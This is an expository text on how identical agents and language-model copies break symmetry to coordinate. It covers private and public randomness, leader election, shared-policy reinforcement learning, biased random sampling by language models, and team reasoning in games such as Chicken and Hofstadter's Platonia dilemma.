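Battle of the sexes was a matching game when its actions were named by venue and an anti-coordination game when they were named insisting and conceding. In the version with venues, swapping both the players and the venue names is the only change of labels that preserves the payoffs. If only the players or only the venue names are swapped, the person who got 2 at the concert now gets 1 there. If both are swapped, the concert lover at the concert becomes the football lover at the match, who also gets 2.

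Suppose first that both copies know the venues by name. The double swap would change these names, so the shared names rule it out, and the rule "go to the concert" brings the copies together. Their tastes also distinguish them, since only one of them prefers the concert. The program could therefore equally contain the rule "go where the football lover wants to go". Each rule always favours one copy, but the other still has no reason to deviate, because an evening alone is worth 0.

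Now suppose that each copy sees only two buttons, "my favourite" and "the other's favourite", so both receive the same input. The double swap exchanges the people and the venues but leaves these labels unchanged, so with these labels it is an ordinary player swap. The copies must therefore choose "my favourite" with the same probability. Their tastes still differ, but neither copy can use this to identify itself, because "the one who prefers its own favourite" describes both.

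Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics propose advising both players in this game to choose their own favourite with the same probability. With the payoffs used earlier, that probability is 2/3, so Row goes to the concert with probability 2/3 and Column with probability 1/3. The equilibrium is symmetric when actions are described by taste, although it looks asymmetric when they are described by venue.

Renaming the actions changes which ones the copies take when they follow the same instruction, and it can remove information they need, although the people, venues, payoffs and all three equilibria stay the same. Copies can translate "my favourite" into "the concert" and use the venue names if they know the whole table, but not if they have only the two buttons.

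The running example can also be described as a matching game, in which the two cars choose between the plans "the northbound car goes first" and "the southbound car goes first" and get through whenever they choose the same one. Copies will always choose the same plan, but a car must know which way it is heading to know which part of the plan is its own. Following "the northbound car goes first" means that one car goes and the other yields, whereas following "go to the concert" means that both people do the same thing.

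## Randomization and how often independent choices differ

Two indistinguishable cars get through the narrow passage half the time if each tosses its own fair coin. The chance falls quickly in larger teams unless the agents can tell each other what they drew.

### The best chance without communication

Suppose *N* copies each pick one of *K* options at the same moment and succeed only if all their picks differ. Because they are copies, they draw from the same distribution, in which option *k* has probability *p*ₖ. Two independent copies both pick option *k* with probability *p*ₖ², so their picks differ with probability 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*_K²).

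The *N* agents in a larger team can divide any set of *N* different options among themselves, one each, in *N*! = *N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1 ways. The probability of each way is the product of the *N* options' probabilities. The chance that all picks differ is therefore *N*! times the sum of these products over all sets of *N* options.

The formula becomes much simpler if all options are equally likely. A second agent avoids the pick of one agent with probability 1 − 1/*K*, a third avoids two different picks with probability 1 − 2/*K*, and so on:

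P(all differ) = (1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

Yuan and colleagues prove that no other shared distribution gives a better chance. If two options have unequal probabilities *a* and *b*, replacing both with their average never lowers the chance. Products that contain neither option stay the same. Products that contain only one keep the same total, because *a* + *b* has not changed. Products that contain both have the factor *ab*, which for a fixed sum is largest when *a* and *b* are equal. The uniform distribution is therefore the best.

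The same formula answers the birthday problem, which asks how likely it is that everyone in a group has a different birthday. With 365 days, 23 people are enough to bring the chance below one half. Copies dividing roles usually have far fewer options to choose from:

| Agents | Options | Best chance that all picks differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0004 |
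| 2 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.90 |

Spare options help a great deal, but a task with five roles to fill has no spare ones.

The bound depends only on the number of agents and options, so, as Yuan and colleagues point out, it holds for every language model and prompt as long as the agents draw from one distribution. In their example, two agents divide eight targets. Each agent picks a target in each step, and if both pick the same one, neither takes it. The agents need at least four steps, which start with eight, six, four and two targets left. The probability that they finish in four steps is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

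This figure is low because the agents must avoid a collision four times in a row. Yuan and colleagues' test allows ten steps. If a collision wastes only the step in which it happens, two agents that pick uniformly among the remaining targets will finish within ten steps about 98% of the time. Independent randomness is therefore a poor way to divide roles in a single attempt, but it can work quite well if the agents can try again.

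How well random choice works also depends on the task. If five agents pick among five roles at random, they fill all five only 4% of the time, but on average they fill 3.4 of them. A team that earns something for each filled role therefore loses much less than one that needs them all. Choosing a single leader is also easier than filling all five roles. If each of five agents volunteers with probability 1/5, the chance that exactly one does is 5 × 1/5 × (4/5)⁴ ≈ 41%.

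Agents that receive different inputs can draw from different distributions. Suppose a hint makes one car go with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. They take different roles with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is better than 0.50 but far from certain.

Yuan and colleagues give a general limit for this case. The overlap *w* between two agents is the sum, over all *K* options, of the smaller of their two probabilities for each option. Both agents pick a given option with a probability of at least the square of the smaller value, so they collide with probability at least *w*²/*K*. They are certain to differ only if *w* is 0, meaning there is no option that both might pick.

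### Private and public randomness

Private randomness consists of draws that each agent makes independently, such as one coin flip per car. Public randomness is a single draw that every agent sees, such as one coin that lands between the two cars. Only private randomness helps copies differ.

If two identical cars follow the rule "go on heads, yield on tails" with a public coin, they both go or both yield. Any other rule also makes them act alike if the public coin is the only source of randomness, because both cars apply the same rule to the same result. If they also have private coins, they can use the public result to set how likely each is to go. But for every public result, that probability is the same for both cars, so they act differently at most half the time.

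A public coin helps divide roles once the players have names. The rule "on heads the northbound car goes first, on tails the southbound car" always gets both cars through and gives each an even chance of going first. The fair plan for battle of the sexes and Chicken uses such a coin, so it also works only if the players can tell which of them is which.

Public randomness can also help agents that need to choose the same action. *Buridan's ass in coordination games* proves that a shared random number lets players guarantee a certain expected payoff when each sees a slightly different version of the payoffs.

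A public random draw can help when the two cars that measured 20.0 and 20.3 metres must make the same choice. With a fixed limit of 20.1 metres, they choose differently every time. If a public draw instead sets the limit anywhere between 0 and 30 metres, the limit falls between their measurements only once in a hundred draws.

Randomness that looks private may be shared, as when two copies have the same seed, and neither can tell from its own draws. This can happen when a program takes its seed from the clock and two copies start at the same moment.

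*The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* cites two cases from computer security. In one, more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same SSH keys, which computers use to identify themselves to each other. The other involved RSA keys, which are based on products of secret prime numbers. Of the certificates found online, 1 in 172 had an RSA key that shared a prime factor with another certificate's key. Anyone who compares two such keys can find the shared factor and break both.

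The same work determines how far agents can share random sources and still elect a leader. When all agents write on a common board, where everyone sees every message but not who wrote it, they can elect a leader only if at least one agent has a random source that no other agent uses. Agents with the same source always remain in the same state, so none of them can become the only leader. An agent with its own source will eventually make random draws that set it apart from all the others.

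Private channels between the agents can make up for some of the sharing. Suppose that three agents use source A and two use source B:

1. Each B agent pairs up with an A agent.
2. The two A agents that have found a partner drop out.
3. One A agent and two B agents remain, so the A agent is now the only one of its kind and becomes the leader.

The method works like Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If the group sizes have no common divisor greater than 1, as with three and two, the probability that the agents have elected a leader approaches 1 over time. With two groups of two, the agents can be connected so that each always has a counterpart in the same state. Two copies that share one seed form a single group of two, so they never elect a leader.

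### Announcing random numbers

Randomness and communication are each of limited use to copies, but together they nearly solve the problem. The table gives the chance that copies with the same input and no names take different roles:

| | Silent | Communicating |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | 0 | 0 |
| **Independent random draws** | At most the bound, which is 1/2 for two agents and two roles | Close to 1 |

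To get close to 1, the agents can use the following protocol:

1. Each agent draws *k* random bits and reads them as a number between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1.
2. Each agent announces its number to all the others.
3. All agents sort the numbers by size. The agent with the largest number takes role 1, the agent with the next largest takes role 2, and so on.
4. If two numbers are equal, the agents draw again.

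Suppose the cars draw 611 and 87, and role 1 is to go first. Both cars have the same two numbers and the same rule, so they agree that the car with 611 goes first. Each car also knows which number is its own, so it knows which role to take.

Two agents that each draw *k* random bits tie with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is 1/1024, or about 0.1%, for 10 bits. For larger teams, the chance that no two numbers are equal follows from the bound above, with 2ᵏ numbers in place of *K* options. Five agents with 10 bits each have at least one tie about 1% of the time. With 20 bits each, they have one about once in 100,000 attempts.

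The agents still rely on their independent draws all being different, but they now draw from a thousand or a million numbers instead of two or five roles. The larger range doesn't help agents that don't communicate. A car that doesn't know the other's number has to turn its own into "go" or "yield" by a rule such as "go if the number is above 511", which is equivalent to tossing a coin.

If tied agents draw again, one bit per round is enough to break the tie eventually. Two agents that each announce one bit per round have a 1/1024 chance of still being tied after ten rounds, the same as if they had announced ten bits at once. This probability never reaches zero, however many rounds they play, which is consistent with Aspnes's argument that coin tosses can't guarantee a leader by a fixed deadline.

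The announcements have to contain the numbers. *Beyond 2-Edge-Connectivity* (2025) studies networks in which messages arrive but have no readable content. It considers nodes without names in a network that is symmetric about one of its links, such as two nodes joined by a single link. Even with random draws, no algorithm that is sure to stop can elect a leader in such a network with probability above 1/2. Two nodes that can only exchange these empty messages therefore have no better guarantee than two that each toss a coin without communicating.

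Patil and colleagues assume that agents can't tell who sent an announcement but can tell how many agents sent the same one, for instance from the strength of a radio signal. An agent can then detect a tie because it can tell that another agent announced the same number. They also assume that every agent hears every announcement within one time step. If agents can only message one another individually, they need another procedure to ensure they all have the same list.

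Patil and colleagues' theorem on the equivalence of roles and order uses this protocol. Its proof treats every tie as a collision, which is correct only if the agents have no random draws beyond the ones they announce. If two tied agents can each still toss a private coin, they take different actions half the time, which would reduce the chance of failure with 10 bits from 1 in 1024 to 1 in 2048. The correction is tiny for long strings, but with no announced bits, the theorem's formula gives two agents no chance of success, while tossing a coin each would give them a chance of 1/2.

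Patil and colleagues credit the protocol to a 2005 journal article by Case and others. In the conference version, *On Learning to Coordinate* (2003), Case, Jain and colleagues showed that a limited number of random bits can make learning programs more powerful coordinators than deterministic ones.

This line of work began with a different task, in which the players try to match. In *Learning to Coordinate; a Recursion Theoretic Perspective*, two players repeatedly choose 0 or 1, each trying to predict the other's choice from the history so far. They succeed if their choices are the same in all but finitely many rounds. Two copies can do this from the start without any random bits. In this task, random bits help a program adapt to an unfamiliar partner, whereas in Patil and colleagues' protocol they give copies different ranks.

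### Learning agents that share a policy

In reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), agents on a team often share one policy because every agent's experience then trains the same neural network, so the team needs less data. Sharing a policy also makes the agents copies of each other. In 2022, Fu and colleagues used the XOR game to show how such teams fail when their members must act differently, and Patil and colleagues build on that work.

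Patil and colleagues propose Diamond Attention, an architecture that builds the protocol of announced random numbers into the network. In every time step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 that all the others can see. The network then hides from each agent every teammate with a lower number. The agent with the highest number sees no teammates and chooses based on the task alone, while the agent with the lowest number takes all its teammates into account. The agents still run the same network, but each now has a different input.

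The researchers compared this design with six standard methods and with a system called MAT, in which agents choose one after another in a fixed order. They tested each trained policy with greedy agents, which always take the policy's most probable action, and with sampling agents, which draw their actions from the policy's probabilities. Each cell gives the success rate for greedy agents, then for sampling agents.

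| Method | Two agents, two actions | Three agents, three actions | Trained with two agents, tested with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard methods | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.22 |
| Fixed order (MAT) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0.44 |
| Random ranking | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Same network without the hiding | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.22 |
| Same network with dropout instead | 0 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.22 | 0 / 0.22 |

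Patil and colleagues describe 0.5 and 0.22 as the baseline scores that random actions reach. For identical agents that don't communicate, these are also the highest possible scores, because they are the best chances that two agents with two options, or three agents with three, all choose differently. The standard methods had therefore found the best policy available to them. Random ranking scored perfectly because its agents also exchange their numbers, not because they learn better.

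Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, had the same success rates as the standard methods. It adds noise to each agent's calculation, but the other agents don't learn what the noise was. It probably didn't help because the agents were still, in effect, tossing coins without telling each other the results.

Agents with random ranking that had trained in pairs failed completely when they had to fill three roles as a team of three, while agents acting at random succeed 22% of the time. One plausible reason is that no agent in a pair has two teammates ranked above it, so the network never learned what the lowest of three should do. If it treats the third-ranked agent like the second, the two collide every time.

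Larger teams are also hard to train. Before the agents have learned to use the ranks, they choose independently and succeed only by luck. With five agents and five actions, this happens about 4% of the time, so they rarely experience the success they are supposed to learn from. Patil and colleagues report that training did not converge with five agents even when they added intermediate rewards, although their list of limitations says that it fails with more than five.

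In richer environments, the ranking matters only in some cases. Patil and colleagues trained four agents to collect food that reappeared in random places. The version without the hiding did about as well as the full version, because the changing positions already made the agents' inputs different.

In a simplified version of the video game StarCraft, the researchers trained teams on one battle and tested them on a larger one. The team with random ranking won 49.7% of the larger battles, while the versions without it or with dropout won none. It did worse in the battle used for training, winning 83.2% of the time while the other methods won every time. The units in these battles stand in different places, so the result is better evidence about transfer to new situations than about copies with the same input.

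### Language models as sources of randomness

Copies of a language model can answer the same prompt differently because each copy's output depends on its own random draws. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it calculates a probability for every candidate, and the software running it draws one at random. But if the model gives one answer nearly all the probability, the copies will almost always agree.

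In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for a random choice 200 times in each of several formats. It answered "heads" in 85% of coin tosses. It chose 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of calls when asked for one from 1 to 10. When the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

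Such preferences make copies at the narrow passage less likely to take different roles. If each copy goes on heads and heads comes up 85% of the time, they take different roles with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.26, about half of what fair coins would give. The effect is larger in the protocol where copies announce numbers. Two copies that choose uniformly from 1 to 100 would tie 1% of the time, but if each says 42 in 78% of calls, they tie at least 61% of the time. Drawing again helps little if the model is still likely to pick the same number.

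Models can state the correct probabilities but fail to choose according to them. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 0.7 and 0.3. A model can therefore correctly work out and state that each copy should decide by tossing a fair coin, while both copies still go.

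The preference seems to come largely from training models to follow instructions. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, models were further from the requested probabilities after this training than before it. In another family, OLMo-2, the gap grew with each of three further stages of training. The earlier versions were also unreliable, and all of them failed on targets with five unequal options.

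Raising a setting called temperature makes a model's probabilities more even, but the preferences are often too strong for this to work. For some targets, Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14 units on a logarithmic scale, which makes the favourite about *e*¹⁴, or 1.2 million, times as likely as the runner-up. The gap is divided by the temperature, so a ratio of 7 to 3 would require a temperature of about 17, but the interface they used allows at most 2. Even where a higher temperature works, it makes every choice more random, including those in which the copies need to match.

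Newer models vary widely in how evenly they choose between equivalent options when told to choose at random. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 such choices, repeating each 50 times. It scored the answers on an index that is 1 for a uniform distribution and 0 if the model always gives the same answer. On English text tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11, GPT 5.1 scored 0.60 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78. Kimi K2.5 dropped to 0.18 when the tasks were in Chinese.

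If a choice between two options had a score of 0.11, the model would pick one of them about 98.5% of the time, and two copies would differ in only 3% of attempts. At 0.78, they would differ in about 36%. Zheng and colleagues had the models give only their final choice, without reasoning first, so models that can reason before answering may score higher.

Reasoning can help if the model uses it to construct a random choice step by step. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) prompts a model to write down a random string first and then calculate its choice from that string. A typical calculation adds up the characters' numerical codes and takes the remainder after division by the number of options. For a coin toss, the choice depends on whether the sum is odd or even.

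The sum can be much fairer than the individual characters. Suppose each character independently has an even code with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. The sum of *n* codes is then even with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.4ⁿ, which is 0.7 for one character and 0.50005 for ten. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version for more than two options, provided most characters are not too heavily biased.

In their tests, the method usually brought models closer to the requested probabilities. Without it, DeepSeek-R1's deviation on a fair coin was about as large as that of a three-to-one split. Two copies choosing with that split would differ in roughly 37% of attempts. The method reduced the deviation by 92%, bringing it close to that of an ordinary random number generator. For a coin that should land on tails 70% of the time, GPT-4o originally scored the same as a model that always answers "tails". The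 method reduced this deviation by 92% too. QwQ-32B was already close to fair on the even coin, and the method did not improve its result there.

By contrast, Jang and colleagues found that step-by-step instructions barely helped GPT-4o, which they attribute to bias in the random number the model draws along the way. This result and the earlier gains may both hold, because a calculation that starts from one biased number passes the bias on, while the many small irregularities in a long string can cancel out. Misaki and Akiba observed a similar failure when a model used only the first character of its string. They also found that smaller models, typically those with fewer than 8 billion parameters, may not carry out the calculation correctly.

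The calculation is deterministic, so copies get different results only if they write different strings. Misaki and Akiba also had a model write strings at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. The strings became more complex as the model reasoned for longer, which they interpret as randomness that the model creates through reasoning alone. This may be enough to vary the answers within one long conversation. But two copies that start from the same prompt at temperature 0 would write the same string and make the same choice, just like two random number generators with the same seed.

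Other remedies bring in randomness from outside the model. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) adapts a standard technique called rejection sampling. The prompt describes a target distribution and a second distribution, and supplies a random sample from the second. The model only decides whether to accept the sample. For example, to turn a fair coin into one that lands on heads 70% of the time, it should accept every head and, on average, three out of seven tails, and request a new toss after each rejection. In the running example, the copies need a fair coin, so they could use the supplied toss directly.

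Misaki and Akiba found that models also chose more fairly when the prompt included a fresh random string for each call. An agent that can run code can call a random number generator itself. In either case, each copy needs an independent draw. If an operator sends every copy the same random string in its prompt, the string is public randomness, and the copies will tend to make the same choice again.

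## Which plan a team of copies should choose

A programmer who writes one program for both cars at the narrow passage has to decide which plan to put into it, and can use the theory of team reasoning to choose. In standard game theory, each player asks what they should do, given what they expect the others to do. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", looks for the combination of actions that is best for the group, and then does their own part in it. Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed this theory to explain choices that seem obvious to people but that standard game theory can't justify.

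### Hi-Lo

The usual example is a game called Hi-Lo, shown here with the scores that Karpus and Radzvilas (2017), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, use:

| Hi-Lo | Column: High | Column: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

"Both High" and "both Low" are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses High with probability 1/3 and gets 2/3 on average, which is less than each gets when both choose Low.

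*Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) explains why standard theory can't show that the players should choose High. A rational player makes the best choice given their beliefs about the other player, which here means choosing High if they expect High and Low if they expect Low. Yet Karpus and Radzvilas report that people choose High more than 90% of the time.

Gold and Sugden set out team reasoning as an argument with four premises. The last three must be common knowledge, which means everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

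1. I am a member of the group.
2. Every member thinks of the group as a single agent.
3. Every member wants the group's score to be as high as possible.
4. One plan gives the group a higher score than any other plan.

The conclusion is that I should do my part in that plan. In Hi-Lo, the plan is "both High", so each player chooses High.

Copies with a deterministic program always match in Hi-Lo, but they may match on Low. Team reasoning provides a reason for choosing High.

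Copies also avoid a dispute between the theory's founders. *Team Reasoning as a Guide to Coordination* (Lahno and Lahno, 2014) explains that Bacharach thought players should reason as a team once it is common knowledge that they all identify with the group. Sugden thinks they also need some assurance that the others will reason this way.

A game in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) shows why assurance can matter. Twenty people each have a button, and anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter would hold back. Bob Wolf, the mathematician who invented the game, would press even if the others were all logicians. If each of the other 19 people holds back with probability 0.9, holding back is worth $135 on average, but at 0.85 it is worth only $46. Twenty agents who know that they run the same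 deterministic program on the same input can each be sure that if they hold back, the others will too.

### Two best plans at the narrow passage

At the narrow passage, the group gets the same highest score whether Row goes and Column yields or Column goes and Row yields. The fourth premise is therefore false, so the conclusion does not follow. Gold and Sugden leave open what a team reasoner should do in such a case, and Lahno and Lahno note that the players need a further rule.

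The cars' shared program can pick one of the tied plans, as it does in the matching game. But neither car knows whether it is Row or Column, so neither knows which part of the plan to follow.

Even a single best plan would not be enough for the cars to coordinate. Suppose both cars scored 1.1 instead of 1 when Row went first. The fourth premise would then be true, and each car could conclude that it should do its part in "Row goes and Column yields". But it would still have to find out whether it was Row or Column. This difficulty is easy to miss in Hi-Lo because both players have the same part.

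Hofstadter describes a similar difficulty between two friends with the same taste in music. Two concerts take place at the same time, and you can't bear to miss the first. You hope your friend Jane will go to the second, because she hears music as you do and her report would be almost as good as being there. But because of that same similarity, Jane can't bear to miss the first concert either.

### The best plan that needs no names

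One reply is that the team should only consider plans that its members can carry out. *What Is Team Reasoning?* (Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science) quotes Bacharach's definition, in which a team reasoner works out the "best possible feasible combination of actions" for the team. For copies with the same input and no names, only symmetric profiles are feasible. The team should therefore choose the best symmetric plan, meaning the symmetric profile with the highest expected score.

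Under this plan, each car at the narrow passage tosses a fair coin, and the cars succeed half the time. Both cars have the same part, so neither needs to know which car it is.

The best symmetric plan may not divide roles at all. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each choose action *a*, *b* or *c*. The team earns 1 if all ten choose *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. Identical robots that try for the larger reward do best by each choosing *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, but this succeeds only 39% of the time. They should all choose *a* unless the larger reward exceeds about 2.6.

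For the same reason, players should sometimes pass over the highest payoffs, as they did when they chose the recognisable $5 object over three indistinguishable $12 ones. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) applies this reasoning to players who have no names either. In its example, a battle of the sexes with a third venue, the first option pays Row 10 and Column 9, the second pays Row 9 and Column 10, and the third pays each of them 9. Players who can't tell which of them is Row and which is Column get at most 4.75 on average from the first two options, so they should choose the third.

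People do not always find this solution. In experiments by Bardsley and colleagues, which Faillo and colleagues describe, four options paid 10 and a fifth paid 9. Aiming for 10 paid only 2.5 on average. Large majorities in Amsterdam chose the 9, but participants in Nottingham chose all five options about equally often. Bardsley and colleagues suspected that other games in the Amsterdam sessions had prompted people to look for the odd one out. Faillo and colleagues found in their own experiment that people were less likely to choose the best option for the group when every other option, taken alone, would have paid both players more.

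At least in a symmetric game, a team that chooses among symmetric profiles does not have to decide between maximizing the sum of its members' payoffs and maximizing the expected payoff of its worst-off member. All members have the same expected payoff under a symmetric plan, so both goals lead to the same plan, although one member may still end up with more than another. Without the restriction to symmetric profiles, the two goals can conflict. Karpus and Radzvilas point out that a team that maximizes the sum may sacrifice one member entirely. In one of their examples, it would choose an outcome that pays one player 5 and the other 0 over one that pays both 2.

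### The Platonia dilemma

Hofstadter applied this kind of reasoning to a larger group in a puzzle he called the Platonia dilemma. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers. Each may send a telegram within 48 hours. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender wins a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody wins. The participants aren't allowed to contact one another or share the prize.

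If all twenty reason alike and reach a definite answer, either they all send a telegram or none of them does, so nobody wins. But they can also let chance decide. If each of *N* people sends a telegram with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one does is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)

The chance that someone wins is highest when *p* = 1/*N*. With twenty people, each person would roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular number came up. The chance is then 20 × 1/20 × (19/20)¹⁹ = (19/20)¹⁹ ≈ 0.38, compared with 0.31 for *p* = 1/40 and 0.27 for *p* = 1/10. As the group grows, the best chance falls only slightly, towards 1/*e* ≈ 0.37.

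Each person's own chance of winning is about 1.9%. If they could draw lots to decide who sends the telegram, it would be 5%.

Many people objected to Hofstadter that a player whose roll means not sending a telegram may as well ignore the die and send one, since they can't win otherwise. Hofstadter replies that someone who would ignore an unwelcome roll never really decided to follow the die. For anyone who doubts their own willpower, he imagines a button that rolls the die and acts on the result at once.

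This reply works for copies, because if one copy's program rolls a die and then sends a telegram whatever the result, all twenty copies send one. It is less convincing for a person who can decide separately from the others. If the other nineteen follow the plan, someone who sends a telegram for certain raises their own chance of winning from 1.9% to 38%, so the best symmetric plan is not an equilibrium.

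### When the best symmetric plan is not an equilibrium

Chicken has the same problem with only two players. Here it has slightly different payoffs from before:

| Chicken | Column: go | Column: yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: go** | 0, 0 | 5, 2 |
| **Row: yield** | 2, 5 | 3, 3 |

Suppose each agent goes with probability *p*. An agent then expects 5(1 − *p*) from going and 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p* from yielding. These are equal when *p* = 1/2, so this is the symmetric equilibrium, and each agent gets 2.5 on average.

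To find the best symmetric plan, we need each agent's expected payoff when both use the same *p*:

5*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 3(1 − *p*)² = 3 + *p* − 4*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 1/8, where it is about 3.06. The agents go much less often than in equilibrium because going has a high payoff only if the other agent yields, and with a high *p*, both go at the same time too often.

| Plan | Expected payoff of each agent | Best an agent can get by changing only its own strategy |
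|---|---|---|
| Each goes with probability 1/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both always yield | 3 | 5 |
| Each goes with probability 1/8 | 3.06 | 4.38 |
| A fair draw decides who goes | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The last plan requires a draw that both agents can see and a way for each to know which role it has been given.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best symmetric plan is not an equilibrium either. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Hofstadter calculates that if both cooperate with probability *p*, each gets 1 + 3*p* − *p*² on average. The best symmetric plan is therefore to always cooperate, but each player would get more by defecting, whatever the other does.

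Hofstadter argues that people who reason alike, and know it, should choose as if they were choosing for everyone. He calls this superrationality. To test it, he asked twenty friends to choose once between cooperating and defecting, with the same choice applying to all nineteen others. His letter stressed that they were all very bright. Six cooperated and earned $15 each, while fourteen defected and earned $43 each. The split shows that his friends weren't copies of one another, and they evidently didn't see themselves that way.

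### When all agents get the same payoff

The conflict between the best symmetric plan and equilibrium disappears if all players always get the same payoff. Emmons and colleagues prove that the best symmetric plan is then a Nash equilibrium. The theorem has four conditions:

- **Common payoff.** Every outcome is worth the same to all players.
- **Finite game.** There are finitely many players and actions. The game may have several steps if each "action" is a complete plan for what to do in every situation.
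- **Player symmetries.** The symmetries reshuffle the players without renaming their actions. Only players that these symmetries can exchange have to use the same strategy.
- **Mixed strategies.** Players can choose any probabilities for their actions, and can therefore shift a tiny probability to any single action.

The plan doesn't have to be the best of all symmetric plans. It is enough that no small change that keeps it symmetric improves it. The proof goes roughly as follows:

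1. Suppose one player could raise the team's expected payoff by switching to action *a*.
2. Let this player, and every player who is interchangeable with it, shift a tiny probability ε to *a*.
3. The chance that this changes exactly one player's action is roughly proportional to ε. The chance that it changes several at once is at most roughly proportional to ε², which is much smaller.
4. If it changes only one player's action, the team gains on average. For a small enough ε, this gain outweighs any loss from several players changing at once.
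5. A small symmetric change has therefore improved the plan, which contradicts the assumption that no such change could.

In Chicken, the fourth step fails because a gain for one agent may be a loss for the other. When each agent goes with probability 1/8, an agent that goes instead of yielding raises its own expected payoff from 2.875 to 4.375 but lowers the other's from 3.25 to 1.75, so the team's total stays the same.

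Suppose the two agents instead pool their payoffs and split them equally. Each then gets 3.5 when one goes and the other yields, 3 when both yield, and 0 when both go. Going with probability 1/8 is still the best symmetric plan and still gives each agent 3.06 on average, but now it is an equilibrium, because if one agent follows the plan, the other averages 3.06 whether it goes or yields.

Sharing the prize would also remove the temptation in the Platonia dilemma. Suppose nineteen people follow the plan. If the twentieth sends a telegram, the group wins when none of the others does, which has probability (19/20)¹⁹. If the twentieth does not, the group wins when exactly one of the others does, which has probability 19 × 1/20 × (19/20)¹⁸. These probabilities are equal, so nobody has a reason to ignore the die.

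The result still holds approximately if payoffs are almost the same. Emmons and colleagues show that if payoffs differ by at most ε, no player can gain more than *k*ε by deviating alone, where *k* depends on the game.

The theorem also implies that once training has brought identical agents to the best symmetric plan, retraining only one of them can't improve the team's score, just as neither coin-tossing taxi could do better by changing its plan alone. Improving the score requires changing both agents. For example, the taxis will get through every time if one always goes and the other always yields.

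Small changes to both cars can also help if they are in opposite directions. If one car goes with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, their chance of taking different roles rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in certain degenerate games, such small changes can improve a best symmetric plan exactly when the plan involves randomizing. In games with random payoffs and two to five players, the best symmetric plan they found involved randomizing in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. Many teams of copies could therefore do better if someone made their programs slightly different.

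### Are symmetric solutions too modest?

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built symmetry into their theory of how rational players choose between equilibria. Faillo and colleagues explain that the theory's recommendation is supposed to be common knowledge, so it can't rely on names that the players don't share. This is the same argument for symmetry as in the story of the two advisers. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics mention another justification, Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally probable when there is no reason to favour one.

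Critics can object that symmetric solutions give agents less than they could get. In Chicken with the payoffs above, the symmetric equilibrium gives each agent 2.5, while dividing the roles by a fair draw would give each 3.5. This gap of 1 has two parts, and the objection is stronger against one than the other.

About 0.44 of it lies between the fair draw and the best symmetric plan. Agents with no names and no other usable difference can't obtain this part, so recommending a symmetric solution to them doesn't waste it. If they acquire names that both understand, they are no longer symmetric, and the theory no longer requires them to act alike. The objection is still good advice for designers, because someone who takes the symmetry for granted may spend a long time finding the best probability for each car when giving the cars different numbers would be more useful.

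The other 0.56 is the gap between the best symmetric plan and the symmetric equilibrium. Copies lose it only because Harsanyi and Selten's theory also requires the solution to be an equilibrium. If one company controls both agents and neither agent can change its program alone, the company has little reason to accept this loss and should have each agent go with probability 1/8.

The requirement makes more sense if the agents have different owners. An owner who changes one agent's program to "always go" raises that agent's expected payoff from 3.06 to 4.38 and lowers the other's to 1.75. If both owners do this, both agents get 0. A fair draw gives a higher expected payoff and also avoids this problem, because neither agent gains by disobeying if the other agent obeys. An agent that draws "yield" gets 2 by obeying and 0 by going, while one that draws "go" gets 5 by obeying and 3 by yielding.

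## Repeated play and lasting divisions of roles

Copies that meet more than once can become different by chance. Suppose the same two cars meet at the narrow passage every morning, and each tosses its own coin to decide whether to go or yield. On Monday both go and on Tuesday both yield, so their histories are still the same. On Wednesday one goes and the other yields, so each car now has a different record of what it did and what the other car did.

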